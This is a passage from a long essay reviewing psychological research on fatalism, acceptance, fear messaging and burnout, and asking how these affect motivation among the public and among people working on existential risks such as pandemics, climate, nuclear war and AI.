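People can stop working on a goal and still care about it. Kappes and Schattke discuss these "frozen" goals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Hubley and Scholer found that people with a larger share of frozen goals had more stress, depression and anxiety. Dwelling on a frozen goal was also associated with feeling worse. A person who leaves work on existential risk but still cares about it may therefore lose her influence over it and still be distressed.

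In another experiment described in the same review, Mayer and Freund had people put aside one of two competing goals, either temporarily or for good. Both groups came to value that goal less, especially those who couldn't return to it. Some of those who could return chose not to, and by then they valued the goal about as little as the people who had no choice. So someone who takes a year off from the work may care less about it by the end, though the people who did return to their goal had lost only a little interest in it.

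Theories of goal adjustment also predict that people will feel bad if they stop feeling committed to a goal but keep working toward it. If this is right, people who say they have accepted doom and are working against it as hard as ever should feel bad. The studies of frozen goals can't settle this, because they concern people who stopped working toward a goal but still cared about it.

### Fifteen minutes of meditation

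Experiments can test whether calming people down lowers their motivation, because researchers assign the calming exercise at random. In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018) had people listen to a short recording that told them to attend to their breathing or bodily sensations. Most of the comparison groups heard the same speaker tell them to let their minds wander, but in one experiment they read the news or wrote about their past month instead. Everyone was then told about a task and said how motivated they were to do it and how many minutes they would spend on it.

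| Participants | Task | Motivation of meditators compared with others | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 Americans online | Hard anagrams | −0.46 | Not measured |
| 148 employed adults in France | Editing a job seeker's cover letters | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| 199 Americans online | Anagrams, for five minutes | −0.39 | Meditators solved 3.1, others 2.4 |
| 90 Americans online | Retyping a legal text, for two minutes | −0.47 | No significant difference |

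When Hafenbrack and Vohs pooled six of their experiments, including unpublished ones, with 745 people in total, motivation was 0.28 standard deviations lower among meditators than in the comparison group. The average meditator was therefore less motivated than about 61% of the comparison group. Across 14 experiments with 1,588 people, meditation made no significant difference to performance.

The meditators were thinking less about the future and felt less alert and excited, which Hafenbrack and Vohs believe lowered their motivation. That would be worrying for people whose job is to think about the next hundred years. But participants reported these states only after finishing the task, so the task may have affected their answers. In the anagram experiment, the difference in thoughts about the future could have been due to chance.

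In another experiment, 99 people thought of uses for a brick. Meditators felt more detached from their problems and obligations, and people who felt more detached concentrated better and came up with more uses. Hafenbrack and Vohs suggest that performance doesn't suffer because better concentration makes up for lower motivation. They did not measure motivation in this experiment, so the trade-off is an inference. This detachment is much closer to switching off after work than to ceasing to care about the outcome.

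The performance results are reassuring about effort on a task someone has already begun, but less so about whether she would begin it or stay with it. In three of the experiments everyone worked for a fixed time, so meditators with low motivation couldn't leave early. None of the experiments let participants choose an easier task. Someone working on pandemics can leave whenever she likes or switch to easier work.

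The loss of motivation may not matter much in a career. Participants rated their motivation straight after a session of 8 to 15 minutes, so the effect might fade within hours. They were also rating tasks that hardly anyone cares about. In Carleton University's *Mindfully Motivated*, the psychologist Aidan Smyth describes preliminary evidence that ten minutes of meditation sustained, and possibly increased, people's motivation towards their personal goals, but not towards an arbitrary laboratory task. If that holds up, a researcher who meditates before work might still want to prevent a pandemic but be less keen to do the dull paperwork that makes up a good deal of prevention, which could slow her down.

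### Guilt and political anger

Some people work on existential risk partly because they feel guilty. An engineer may believe she helped build something dangerous, or a biologist may regret publishing a method others could misuse. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments, with more than 1,400 people, on how meditation affects the wish to make amends. The participants were in the United States and Portugal (Foster School of Business, *Got Guilt?*). In the first experiment, they wrote about either something that had made them feel guilty or the previous day, and then listened to a recording. Meditation reduced their guilt.

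In another experiment, people said how they would divide an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for someone they had wronged, a charity for flood victims in Africa, and themselves. The University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022) reports that those who had meditated allocated about 17% less to the person they had wronged. The researchers attributed this to the meditators' lower guilt. The experiment didn't test what people would do with real money.

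But a different kind of meditation, which cultivates love and goodwill towards other people, relieved stress without reducing the wish to make amends. INSEAD Knowledge's *Meditating Away a Guilty Conscience* attributes this to people focusing more on others. The result is evidence against the simple view that any relief weakens the motivation to act, since what people think about while they calm down seems to matter too. Hafenbrack and other colleagues had also found in 2020 that mindfulness made people more helpful. The two findings are compatible if meditation makes people more willing to help in general but takes away the motivation that guilt provides.

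Brett Ford and colleagues studied emotions closer to those of campaigners. For *The Political Is Personal* (2023), they had about 1,000 Americans keep diaries for two or three weeks. Political events regularly upset people, and the upset went with worse wellbeing but also more motivation to volunteer or protest. People who distracted themselves or found a less upsetting way to look at the events felt better but were less motivated to act. The researchers then ran experiments that supported the same trade-off.

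This is probably the best evidence that relief can reduce political effort, because the distress came from real events that people might do something about. But it concerns motivation, and nobody measured whether people acted, for example by attending a protest. Distraction and a more comforting interpretation also differ from accepting a feeling. Someone who tells herself that a new law may not be so bad has changed her mind about the law, at least temporarily, but she could accept her anger and still think the law is as bad as she first thought.

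### Belief in an immortal soul

Religion offers a much older way to accept the end of humanity. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports five studies in which people read an article predicting that end. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than people who didn't. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) explains that the second study, with 81 participants, also included an unrelated scientific article. Believers and non-believers accepted that article about equally, so believers weren't simply more willing to trust whatever they read.

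The researchers then reminded some of the believers of symbolic immortality, living on through one's work, fame or effect on a community. These believers agreed with the prediction less than others did, in samples of 80, 144 and 74 people. Unlike a soul, a reputation can't outlast humanity. In the last study, the researchers set the predicted end 50 to 200 years away so that participants' own families would be safe, and the pattern was the same.

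Lifshin and colleagues measured agreement with an article, so their studies don't show whether people who believe in a soul would do less to prevent extinction. The samples were small, and because the researchers couldn't assign belief at random, believers may have differed from the others in many ways. Comfort might help people accept that the danger is real, since someone who isn't terrified by a forecast can read it calmly, while someone who hopes for lasting fame may look for reasons to dismiss it. But the person who hopes for fame also has more to lose, and might work harder once convinced.

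### Acceptance that comes with a plan

Acceptance and commitment therapy, which the psychologist Steven Hayes and his colleagues began developing in the 1980s, depends on separating feelings from goals. Patients learn to accept painful thoughts and feelings without struggling against them. They also work out what they value and commit to acting on it. A patient who is afraid of flying but wants to visit her sister gets on the plane while she is still afraid.

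Priscilla Branstetter-Rost and colleagues tested a small part of this question in 2009 by having 99 people hold a hand in painfully cold water for as long as they could. People who had learned to accept the pain lasted longer than those with no training, and people who had also connected the pain with something they valued lasted longer still. The untrained group gave the lowest pain ratings, so the trained groups didn't last longer because they felt less pain. The result is evidence against the idea that acceptance always makes people give up.

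Unlike most others in this field, the experiment measured behavior, but that behavior lasted only minutes and helped no one. The participants also had no way to confuse accepting pain with accepting an outcome, which people worried about extinction can easily do because they fear the outcome itself.

Activists have described something similar. Paul Gorski interviewed social justice educators who had burned out and turned to practices such as yoga and meditation, and they said these practices had helped them carry on. As with his other interviews on burnout, the sample limits what one can conclude, because he would have had trouble finding anyone who took up meditation, felt much better and left activism for good.

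Less research bears directly on accepting uncertainty. Kappes and Schattke describe an "action crisis", in which a person who keeps meeting obstacles can't decide whether to go on. They weigh whether the goal is possible while trying to plan the next step, and they tend to feel worse and be less healthy. The fourth researcher doesn't know whether the detector will work, but if she has already decided which test results would make her drop it, she won't have to ask herself every morning whether to continue.

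In "Here's the exit", Valentine advises people to deal with their fear before working on AI risk. A commenter objected that people throughout history have done good work while still sorting out their emotions, and that one can do both at once. Others added that healing can become as endless as worrying, and said they knew people it had paralysed. Some readers said they had never felt the terror Valentine describes and still thought AI would probably kill everyone. One found that expecting doom made them more motivated and self-confident. Advice that relieves one person's panic could therefore take away another's motivation.

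Another commenter proposed settling this by giving the same research problem to a frightened group and a calm group and seeing which made more progress. The experiment would be more informative if people could choose between several problems, including some pleasant, unimportant ones. Otherwise it couldn't detect whether people who had calmed down had also lost interest in the hard problems.

A third commenter imagined someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying every combination at one per second would take almost 28 hours. Her life doesn't depend on the next few minutes, but she would be foolish not to start now. Valentine's defenders can reply that a pounding heart won't help her and may well make her mistype the right code. She should accept that she is frightened and that she has no idea how long it will take. But if she also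 accepts dying in the room, she may stop typing before she finds the code.

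## What fatalism does to public action on climate, nuclear war and AI

People who hear on the news that climate change, nuclear war or AI could destroy humanity usually don't know whether the disaster can be prevented, or whether they would have any say in preventing it. Some conclude that disaster is likely, and others that nobody can prevent it. Only the second group is fatalistic, although people in either group might say "we're doomed".

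Suppose the fourth researcher wants members of the public to write to the ministry about DNA screening, and has one side of a leaflet to persuade them. She should describe the outbreak in detail if fear makes people act, but if it makes them give up, she should use the space to explain what the rules would do and how to comment on them. Surveys and experiments on the general public can help her choose, as long as participants answer separate questions about the danger and the remedy.

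### Whether people think extinction is preventable

Few people seem to be fatalists about human extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether humanity could do anything that would at least slightly reduce the risk, and 92.4% said yes. Another 568 Americans answered a stricter question, whether society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century, and about two thirds of them answered above the midpoint of the scale.

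People had much less faith in their own ability to reduce the risk. A third sample, of 251 Americans, rated how much different actors could reduce it if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent).

| Actor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Governments | 5.78 |
| For-profit companies | 4.87 |
| Social movements | 3.99 |
| Non-profit organisations | 3.90 |
| Influential individuals | 3.89 |
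| Typical individual citizens | 3.04 |

Someone with these views isn't a fatalist, because she thinks governments could change the outcome, but she may still behave like one. She has little reason to write to a ministry if she thinks citizens can't do much and social movements can do only a moderate amount. A cynic could also give governments a seven while expecting them to do nothing, because the wording includes "if they wanted".

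Raising people's concern doesn't necessarily change what they want done. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them to consider a risk to a single city before they considered extinction. This half said a lower chance of extinction would justify making preventing it society's top priority, with a median of 9.5% compared with 20% in the other half. But when they had to choose between reducing extinction risk and improving things like healthcare or schools, they gave extinction risk no more priority than the other half did.

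Answers about priorities are also inconsistent. Of the 185 Americans in the first survey, 62.7% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But 71.4% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority, so at least 34% gave both answers. In the survey of 251 people, extinction ranked sixth out of eight issues, ahead of only transport and car crashes. These are all opinions about what society should do, and no participant had to do anything about extinction.

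The survey that Steven Pinker cited as evidence that doom makes people withdraw is similarly ambiguous. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran it, reported in 2015 that about half of respondents agreed that people facing a grim future had to look after their own, but almost 80% agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter must have agreed with both, so people who believe they have to look after their own haven't necessarily given up on wider change.

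### Five beliefs about the end of the world

Many people expect the world to end much sooner than Coleman's respondents did. In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people and then surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

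They didn't all mean extinction. Billet says in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people have the collapse of civilisation in mind, or its transformation into a utopia, while others imagine a comet destroying the earth. The questionnaire therefore measures five beliefs separately:

- how soon the end will come;
- whether human beings will cause it;
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it;
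- how much influence one personally has over it;
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

The belief about timing is pessimistic, at least for people who think the end will be bad. The belief about influence is close to personal efficacy. Belief in a divine cause can amount to fatalism if God's plan leaves no room for human choices, but many believers think God works through people.

Billet and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support three extreme actions against it. These were spending 10% of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

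People who expected the end soon supported these actions more and considered the risks more severe, the opposite of what we would expect if pessimism made people give up. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports the same pattern among people who thought humans would cause the end, but those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support preventive measures. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) reports that these patterns remained after the researchers controlled for traits such as neuroticism and conservatism.

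StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs explained roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. That is a fairly strong relationship for an opinion survey, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4. The article compares it with political conservatism, which explained less than 6%, but that figure is for variation in end-of-world beliefs rather than in people's views of the risks.

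People who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate risk, as one might expect, but also more supportive of extreme action against it. This puzzled the researchers, and the pattern remained after they accounted for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

The choice of actions may explain some of it. Somebody who looks forward to the end of the present order might like the idea of overthrowing the government, whatever the stated purpose. Nietzsche's active nihilist, for example, would support it without caring about supply chains or pandemics. If this is right, people who welcome that end should support revolution more than others do but be no keener on spending 10% of GDP. Some respondents may also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would raise their scores on both measures being compared.

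Billet told DW that people who think they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. They may get some of the relief of soft salvation while still believing their actions matter. The believers in an immortal soul who accepted predictions of humanity's end may have had only the relief, but nobody asked them whether they thought they had a role.

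Support for the three extreme actions is also a poor measure of engagement. A person can favour martial law in a survey and never attend a meeting, and a devoted campaigner for DNA screening would probably oppose martial law. Some people who expect God to end the world may reject these actions because they dislike coups, but would support an ordinary regulation. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence on end-times belief and climate attitudes as mixed, and mentions a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a chance of renewal rather than mere destruction.

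### Climate change

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Finland and Nigeria. 56% agreed that climate change made them think "humanity is doomed". *Hope and Fear* recounts that 75% said the future was frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children.

The 56% of young people who said humanity is doomed have not necessarily given up. They could mean that nothing would help, or that governments are failing and they are furious about it. The survey found more distress among those who thought their government was responding badly and felt betrayed by it, and people who have stopped caring are unlikely to feel betrayed. The researchers asked about thoughts, feelings and effects on daily life, so their data can't show whether the people who felt doomed protested or voted more or less than the others.

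Anxiety doesn't usually seem to stop people from acting. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* says that intense anxiety sometimes paralyses people, but that research increasingly finds it prompts them to act, especially when they also have hope and ways to cope.

Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, tested fatalism more directly, using two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to report changing their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while those who thought it was unstoppable were less likely to do either. A single question about "doom" would have hidden this difference.

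Mayer and Smith use "climate fatalism" for the belief that climate change is unstoppable together with a sense that one can't make an impact. But "unstoppable" is ambiguous. Past emissions have already warmed the planet, and some further warming will happen whatever anyone does, so a well-informed person could call climate change unstoppable and still think people can halve the damage. If some of their fatalists meant only that some warming is unavoidable, the real fatalists may have been even less active than the averages suggest.

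The surveys also can't show whether the fatalism or the unwillingness to act came first. A man who doesn't want to pay more for petrol has a motive to decide that paying is pointless, and if he is argued out of that excuse, he may find another. Experimenters could test for this by telling some people that a climate tax would cost them a lot and others that it would cost them nothing, then asking both groups whether climate change can be stopped.

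In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Jennifer Marlon and colleagues (2019) distinguished two kinds of doubt among Americans. People who doubted that humanity would do what was needed tended to support climate policy more and to be more politically engaged. Support and engagement tended to be lower among those with the fatalistic view that people couldn't do anything about the problem. The first kind of doubt is close to what a cynic believes, so some distrust of humanity is evidently compatible with campaigning. But these are again correlations, and engagement was measured by what people said they had done or would do.

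#### Experiments with gloomy messages

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a comparison group, which read a passage of literature. One exercise aimed to produce negative emotions with a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change would do.

Participants then said whether they believed in climate change, whether they supported various policies, and whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, a dull task measured what they would actually do. They could search up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page they finished.

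In the study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the gloomy message increased people's willingness to share the fact by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the comparison group. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who began with little or moderate belief in climate change.

The researchers suggest two explanations for the fall in tree planting. People may have felt that a few trees were futile against so large a problem, which would be fatalism, or they may have run out of patience with the online survey, since the exercises that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. One of these exercises was writing a letter to a child who would read it in the future, describing what the writer was doing about climate change. It reduced tree planting even though it raised support for policy more than any other exercise, and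 so is unlikely to have made people feel helpless.

When the researchers adjusted for time, some exercises still reduced tree planting, while five others increased it, so impatience may not be the whole explanation. Improvements are also hard to detect because just over half of the comparison group completed all eight pages, the maximum possible.

Even a person who thought the trees were futile wouldn't necessarily be a fatalist about the climate. She might reasonably conclude that a carbon tax would achieve more, skip the numbers, and write to her representative instead. To distinguish her from somebody who has given up, researchers would need to offer several actions of different importance.

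Danielle Goldwert, Vlasceanu and others later tested 17 messages on more than 31,000 Americans to see which would increase public, political and financial advocacy. The most consistently effective message emphasised what people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part. That supports the view that people need to believe in a remedy, but because the message combined the two appeals, it's unclear how much of the effect came from believing that collective action works.

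#### Fear with a remedy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation for why frightening messages work on some people and not others. People who hear a warning judge how serious the danger is for them and whether they can do something effective about it. If they feel able to respond, they try to control the danger. If the danger seems greater than their ability to deal with it, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding the warning is exaggerated.

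A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments on frightening messages, with more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour moderately, and they worked better when they also told people that they could take the recommended action and that it would help. The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which is hard to reconcile with Kim Witte's theory that people who feel unable to deal with a threat try to control their fear instead of the danger.

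Much of this research concerns health, where people can often remove most of their own risk by quitting smoking or getting vaccinated. Readers of the leaflet can't remove their risk of dying in an engineered pandemic. At most, each can add one voice to a campaign. Telling them "you can do it" would therefore mislead them, and the leaflet should explain what several thousand letters could achieve.

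Leaving out the danger wouldn't be wise either, because the Americans who read Hornsey and Fielding's good news about carbon emissions became less motivated and felt no more able to help. The fourth researcher should probably describe the outbreak briefly, then say which rule would make it less likely, who will decide on the rule, and by what date people need to contact them.

### Nuclear war

During the arms race of the early 1980s, Americans who took nuclear war seriously included campaigners, who marched and lobbied for disarmament, and survivalists, who stored food and built shelters. In *The Threat of Nuclear War* (1983), the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared these groups with each other and with people who belonged to neither. Campaigners tended to think that people could prevent a nuclear war but couldn't survive one, while survivalists tended to think the opposite.

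| | War is survivable | War is not survivable |
|---|---|---|
| **War is preventable** | Reason to campaign and to prepare | Reason to campaign |
| **War is not preventable** | Reason to prepare | Little reason to do either |

Survivalists were therefore fatalists about whether war would come but not about whether they would live through it, and they worked hard to prepare. A survey that counted hours spent on nuclear war would make them look as engaged as the campaigners, although stockpiling food does nothing to prevent a war. People who expect civilisation to collapse and put their energy into a vegetable garden are likewise preparing for a disaster rather than trying to prevent it.

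Fatalism leads to inaction only when people believe they can neither prevent a catastrophe nor prepare for its aftermath. The prospect of extinction pushes people towards this view because nobody would survive. Someone who comes to believe that an AI catastrophe is inevitable and would kill everyone can only enjoy the time she has left or look for a flaw in her reasons for thinking it inevitable.

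Tyler and McGraw's comparison can't establish that these beliefs made anyone a campaigner or a survivalist. The beliefs may instead have followed from the behavior, since members of a disarmament group hear every week that war is preventable and would kill everyone, and people who have just paid for a shelter would rather not believe it is useless. Still, the comparison looked at people who had actually done something, sometimes something expensive, and most surveys can't provide that kind of evidence.

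Most people belonged to neither group. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed research showing that the typical American thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, expected not to survive one, and supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but rarely worried about war and did nothing to prevent it. People who became active tended to think about the danger more and to have more faith in political action.

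People who support a cause without acting on it needn't be fatalists. A person who thinks war is unlikely, and has children to feed, can leave the matter to others without thinking it hopeless. The people who feared war and saved less money were at least responding to the danger, but Russett and Slemrod's surveys didn't show whether they thought anyone could prevent a war. Fiske's review relies mostly on what people told interviewers, though in this case they had little reason to understate how active they were.

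### AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talking about extinction is a bad way to get the public to act on AI. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State, a communications agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to demand strong government policies on AI risk, including the risk of extinction, so they have no reason to play extinction down. However, campaigners can be too quick to generalise from a message test.

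In their test, with 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. They had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but people ranked AI as less important than problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

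Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction perform badly. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly improving AI feels unrealistic. And they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but none is fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done. A respondent who is unmoved by such a message might be a fatalist or might just think extinction won't happen. Showing people the same warning with and without a specific proposal would help to distinguish these explanations. If the proposal made a large difference, hopelessness would be part of the problem.

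They recognise that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward example for them, since it showed destruction on an enormous scale and they count it as a success in mobilising the public. They reply that the film didn't seem abstract because people knew about Hiroshima and many viewers had lived through the Second World War. That may be part of the reason, but viewers in 1983 could also join a large movement that already had a simple demand, a freeze on nuclear weapons. About a million people had marched in New York the year before. Someone frightened by a film about AI in 2025 would have had more trouble finding out where to march and what to ask for.

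Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of warnings from prominent scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A search is an action, unlike a survey answer, but it shows only curiosity. Public feeling about AI can also change quickly after a single event, as it did here, so the 2025 ranking of messages may not last.

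If the ranking is right, campaigners could attract many more people by talking about jobs and children, and hope that once voters care about AI, politicians will regulate all of it. Trippenbach and colleagues favour this approach. But voters who worry about chatbots and children may stop pressing for regulation once they get a good law on those issues. Such a law would be worth having, but it might do nothing to stop a company from building a system it can't control. A campaigner could then spend three years on it without reducing the risk that first worried her.

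Warning people that powerful AI is coming soon doesn't seem to rouse them either. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave American adults different forecasts of when such AI would arrive. They report that a nearer date had little effect on which policies people supported or how much they worried about losing their jobs to automation.

This is a useful check on Billet's survey, in which people who thought the end was near were more supportive of drastic action. They had presumably held that belief for years, often as part of a religious or political outlook, which a researcher can't give someone by changing a date in a paragraph. The studies also differ in subject, since Menon and Zhang asked about work and automation rather than the end of the world. They found no sign that short timelines make the public despair, but they didn't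 set out to measure despair.

### From the public to professionals

The difference between "this will probably happen" and "nothing can stop it" applies to people who work on existential risk as much as to anyone else. It would be surprising if a belief that goes with less action in 48 countries had no effect on researchers. But the sizes of the effects found in the public can't be assumed to hold for researchers, because willingness to pay a little more for fuel, or to check another page of numbers to get a tree planted, is very weak evidence of whether a biologist will spend a tenth year on a pathogen detector.

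Frightening messages may also affect professionals differently because of the kind of people who enter the field. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety to act, and suspect that these people are unusually able to think about death and remain effective. People who were paralysed by the warnings would have been less likely to apply. A message that puts off most of the public could therefore have recruited the fourth researcher's colleagues, who may then overestimate how well it will work on everyone else.

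Professionals have also usually heard the arguments before. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of people with at least a year of relevant work or a master's-level understanding of machine learning. They rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after reading a short text, and none of the texts changed their beliefs significantly. This suggests that one gloomy essay won't turn someone who knows the field into a fatalist. But the respondents were AI experts in general, not specifically people trying to prevent a catastrophe, and the survey didn't measure how hard they worked. Neither this survey nor any experiment on the public comes close to testing the effect of working under a gloomy supervisor for years.

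Personal efficacy probably differs most. The Americans who gave typical citizens 3.04 out of 7 were being fairly realistic, since one more letter seldom changes a rule. A specialist has more influence and sees more evidence of it, because she finds out whether the detector worked and whether the ministry changed the draft. This evidence could protect her from fatalism, but several years of bad results could make her more fatalistic than any leaflet would. Her mistakes also matter more. If a member of the public wrongly decides that commenting is useless, the ministry receives one letter fewer out of 5,000, but if a researcher does, it may hear from nobody who knows how easily a customer could split a dangerous DNA order between two companies.

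## What is known about people who work on long-term risks

There seems to be no published long-term study of who gives up working on existential risk and why. The nearest substitute is a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, which makes free tools for reasoning and self-improvement. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good with their careers. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, were mostly aged 25 to 45, and had typically spent less than ten years in the field.

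Respondents chose the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent chose six.

| Challenge | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
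| Fear of death, for oneself or others | 22% |

In a sample of about 80 people described in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), 52% said these challenges at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

These answers describe people's feelings, their thoughts about leaving, and their opinions of their own work. In the sample, 60% said they had imposter syndrome, which may well lead people to underrate their work. People who consider leaving may also stay. In a large meta-analysis of ordinary jobs by Rodger Griffeth and colleagues (2000), even a definite intention to quit had a correlation of only about 0.38 with quitting, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in who quit.

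The respondents were also self-selected. Clearer Thinking advertised the survey as one about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, so people who had such challenges had more reason to click on the link. If only 30% of people in these fields had trouble switching off, but they were five times as likely as their colleagues to fill in the questionnaire, 68% of the answers would come from them, the same share as in the survey.

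The invitation was open to former as well as current workers in the field, but Greenberg doesn't report how many former workers replied or whether their answers differed. People who left in disgust years ago probably no longer read the forum where the invitation appeared, so if hopelessness drives people out, a survey like this will underestimate how common it is.

### Caring too much or giving up

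More than twice as many people reported trouble switching off as reported hopelessness or depression. One simple interpretation is that people in this field are much more likely to suffer from caring too much than from having given up. If the 80 answers came from a random sample, the true figures would probably lie between 58% and 78% for trouble switching off and between 19% and 39% for hopelessness or depression, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap.

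But people can lie awake over work for reasons that have little to do with humanity's survival, such as a deadline or a fear of disappointing their manager. Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says on the show that she thought she wanted to work harder purely for impact, but then noticed she also wanted people to admire her. Difficulty switching off is therefore only a rough sign of attachment to the outcome.

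The 29% is an even rougher sign of fatalism. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness and depression into one answer because they often go together. A researcher whose marriage is ending could tick that box while believing firmly that her work matters. A contented fatalist might tick nothing. The resigned researcher in the pandemic group, for example, sleeps well, enjoys her history of quarantine and has no psychological challenge to report.

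The percentages also don't show how many of the people who felt hopeless or depressed had trouble switching off. It could be all or none of them. The survey supports a modest version of the reading, that strain from staying involved was more common than hopelessness among people willing to answer it. To count fatalists, researchers would have to ask respondents how likely they think catastrophe is with their work and without it.

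Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk, and their accounts suggest that the distress changes over time. Some people feel a high when they first take the risks seriously, then enter a constant low-level state of emergency and check the news compulsively. Later, some alternate between frantic work and collapse, and some feel powerless once they realise the problem is harder than they thought. Therapists only see people who seek help, so this pattern may be typical of patients but not of their colleagues. If it is common, a field with many newcomers will have a lot of anxiety now and more hopelessness in ten years.

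Some respondents, by contrast, said their anxiety fell once they began doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that they could rate how much the work had harmed their mental health but had no way to say it had helped. For these respondents, a sense of efficacy seems to have come from working, though in theories of motivation it usually comes first. Greenberg compares this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients do things they used to value without waiting to feel like it, and usually enjoy them more than they predicted. He thinks people can get relief this way without first deciding whether anything matters. The nihilist in the pandemic group could try it by writing one new paragraph for the ministry. His mood would be a better measure of success than whether he still believes nothing matters.

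### The subject or the job

When a summary of the survey appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers disagreed about what causes the strain. One commenter suspected that the field had simply reproduced the long hours and competition for status of other ambitious workplaces, and that the more obvious explanation, the difficulty of thinking about extinction all day, was partly a flattering story.

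He compared the figures with surveys of early-career academics that a chatbot had helped him find. In an international survey by the journal Nature, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, while 45% of the people in Greenberg's survey had considered cutting back or leaving. A meta-analysis found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of PhD students, compared with the 29% in Greenberg's survey who reported hopelessness or depression. Among 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin, 24% were severely lonely, though that was during the pandemic.

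The questions differ too much to show which group is worse off. But the comparison removes a reason for blaming the subject matter, because many of these academics were miserable even though most were presumably not working on the end of the world.

Another reader replied that academia is notorious for poor pay and insecure contracts, while AI safety is well funded. The reader argued that if people in AI safety are just as unhappy without those problems, the subject itself must be part of the cause. The commenter answered that jobs in AI safety aren't secure either, because much of the money goes into fellowships lasting a few months, after which people apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship.

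Some evidence from MATS, a programme that trains people for research on AI safety, supports him. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations were hiring very selectively and shutting out promising candidates. In an earlier MATS survey, one former participant said they had spent years applying for any AI safety job that fitted their constraints. They had come to doubt that they would make a difference, and had found working on short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research gruelling and lonely.

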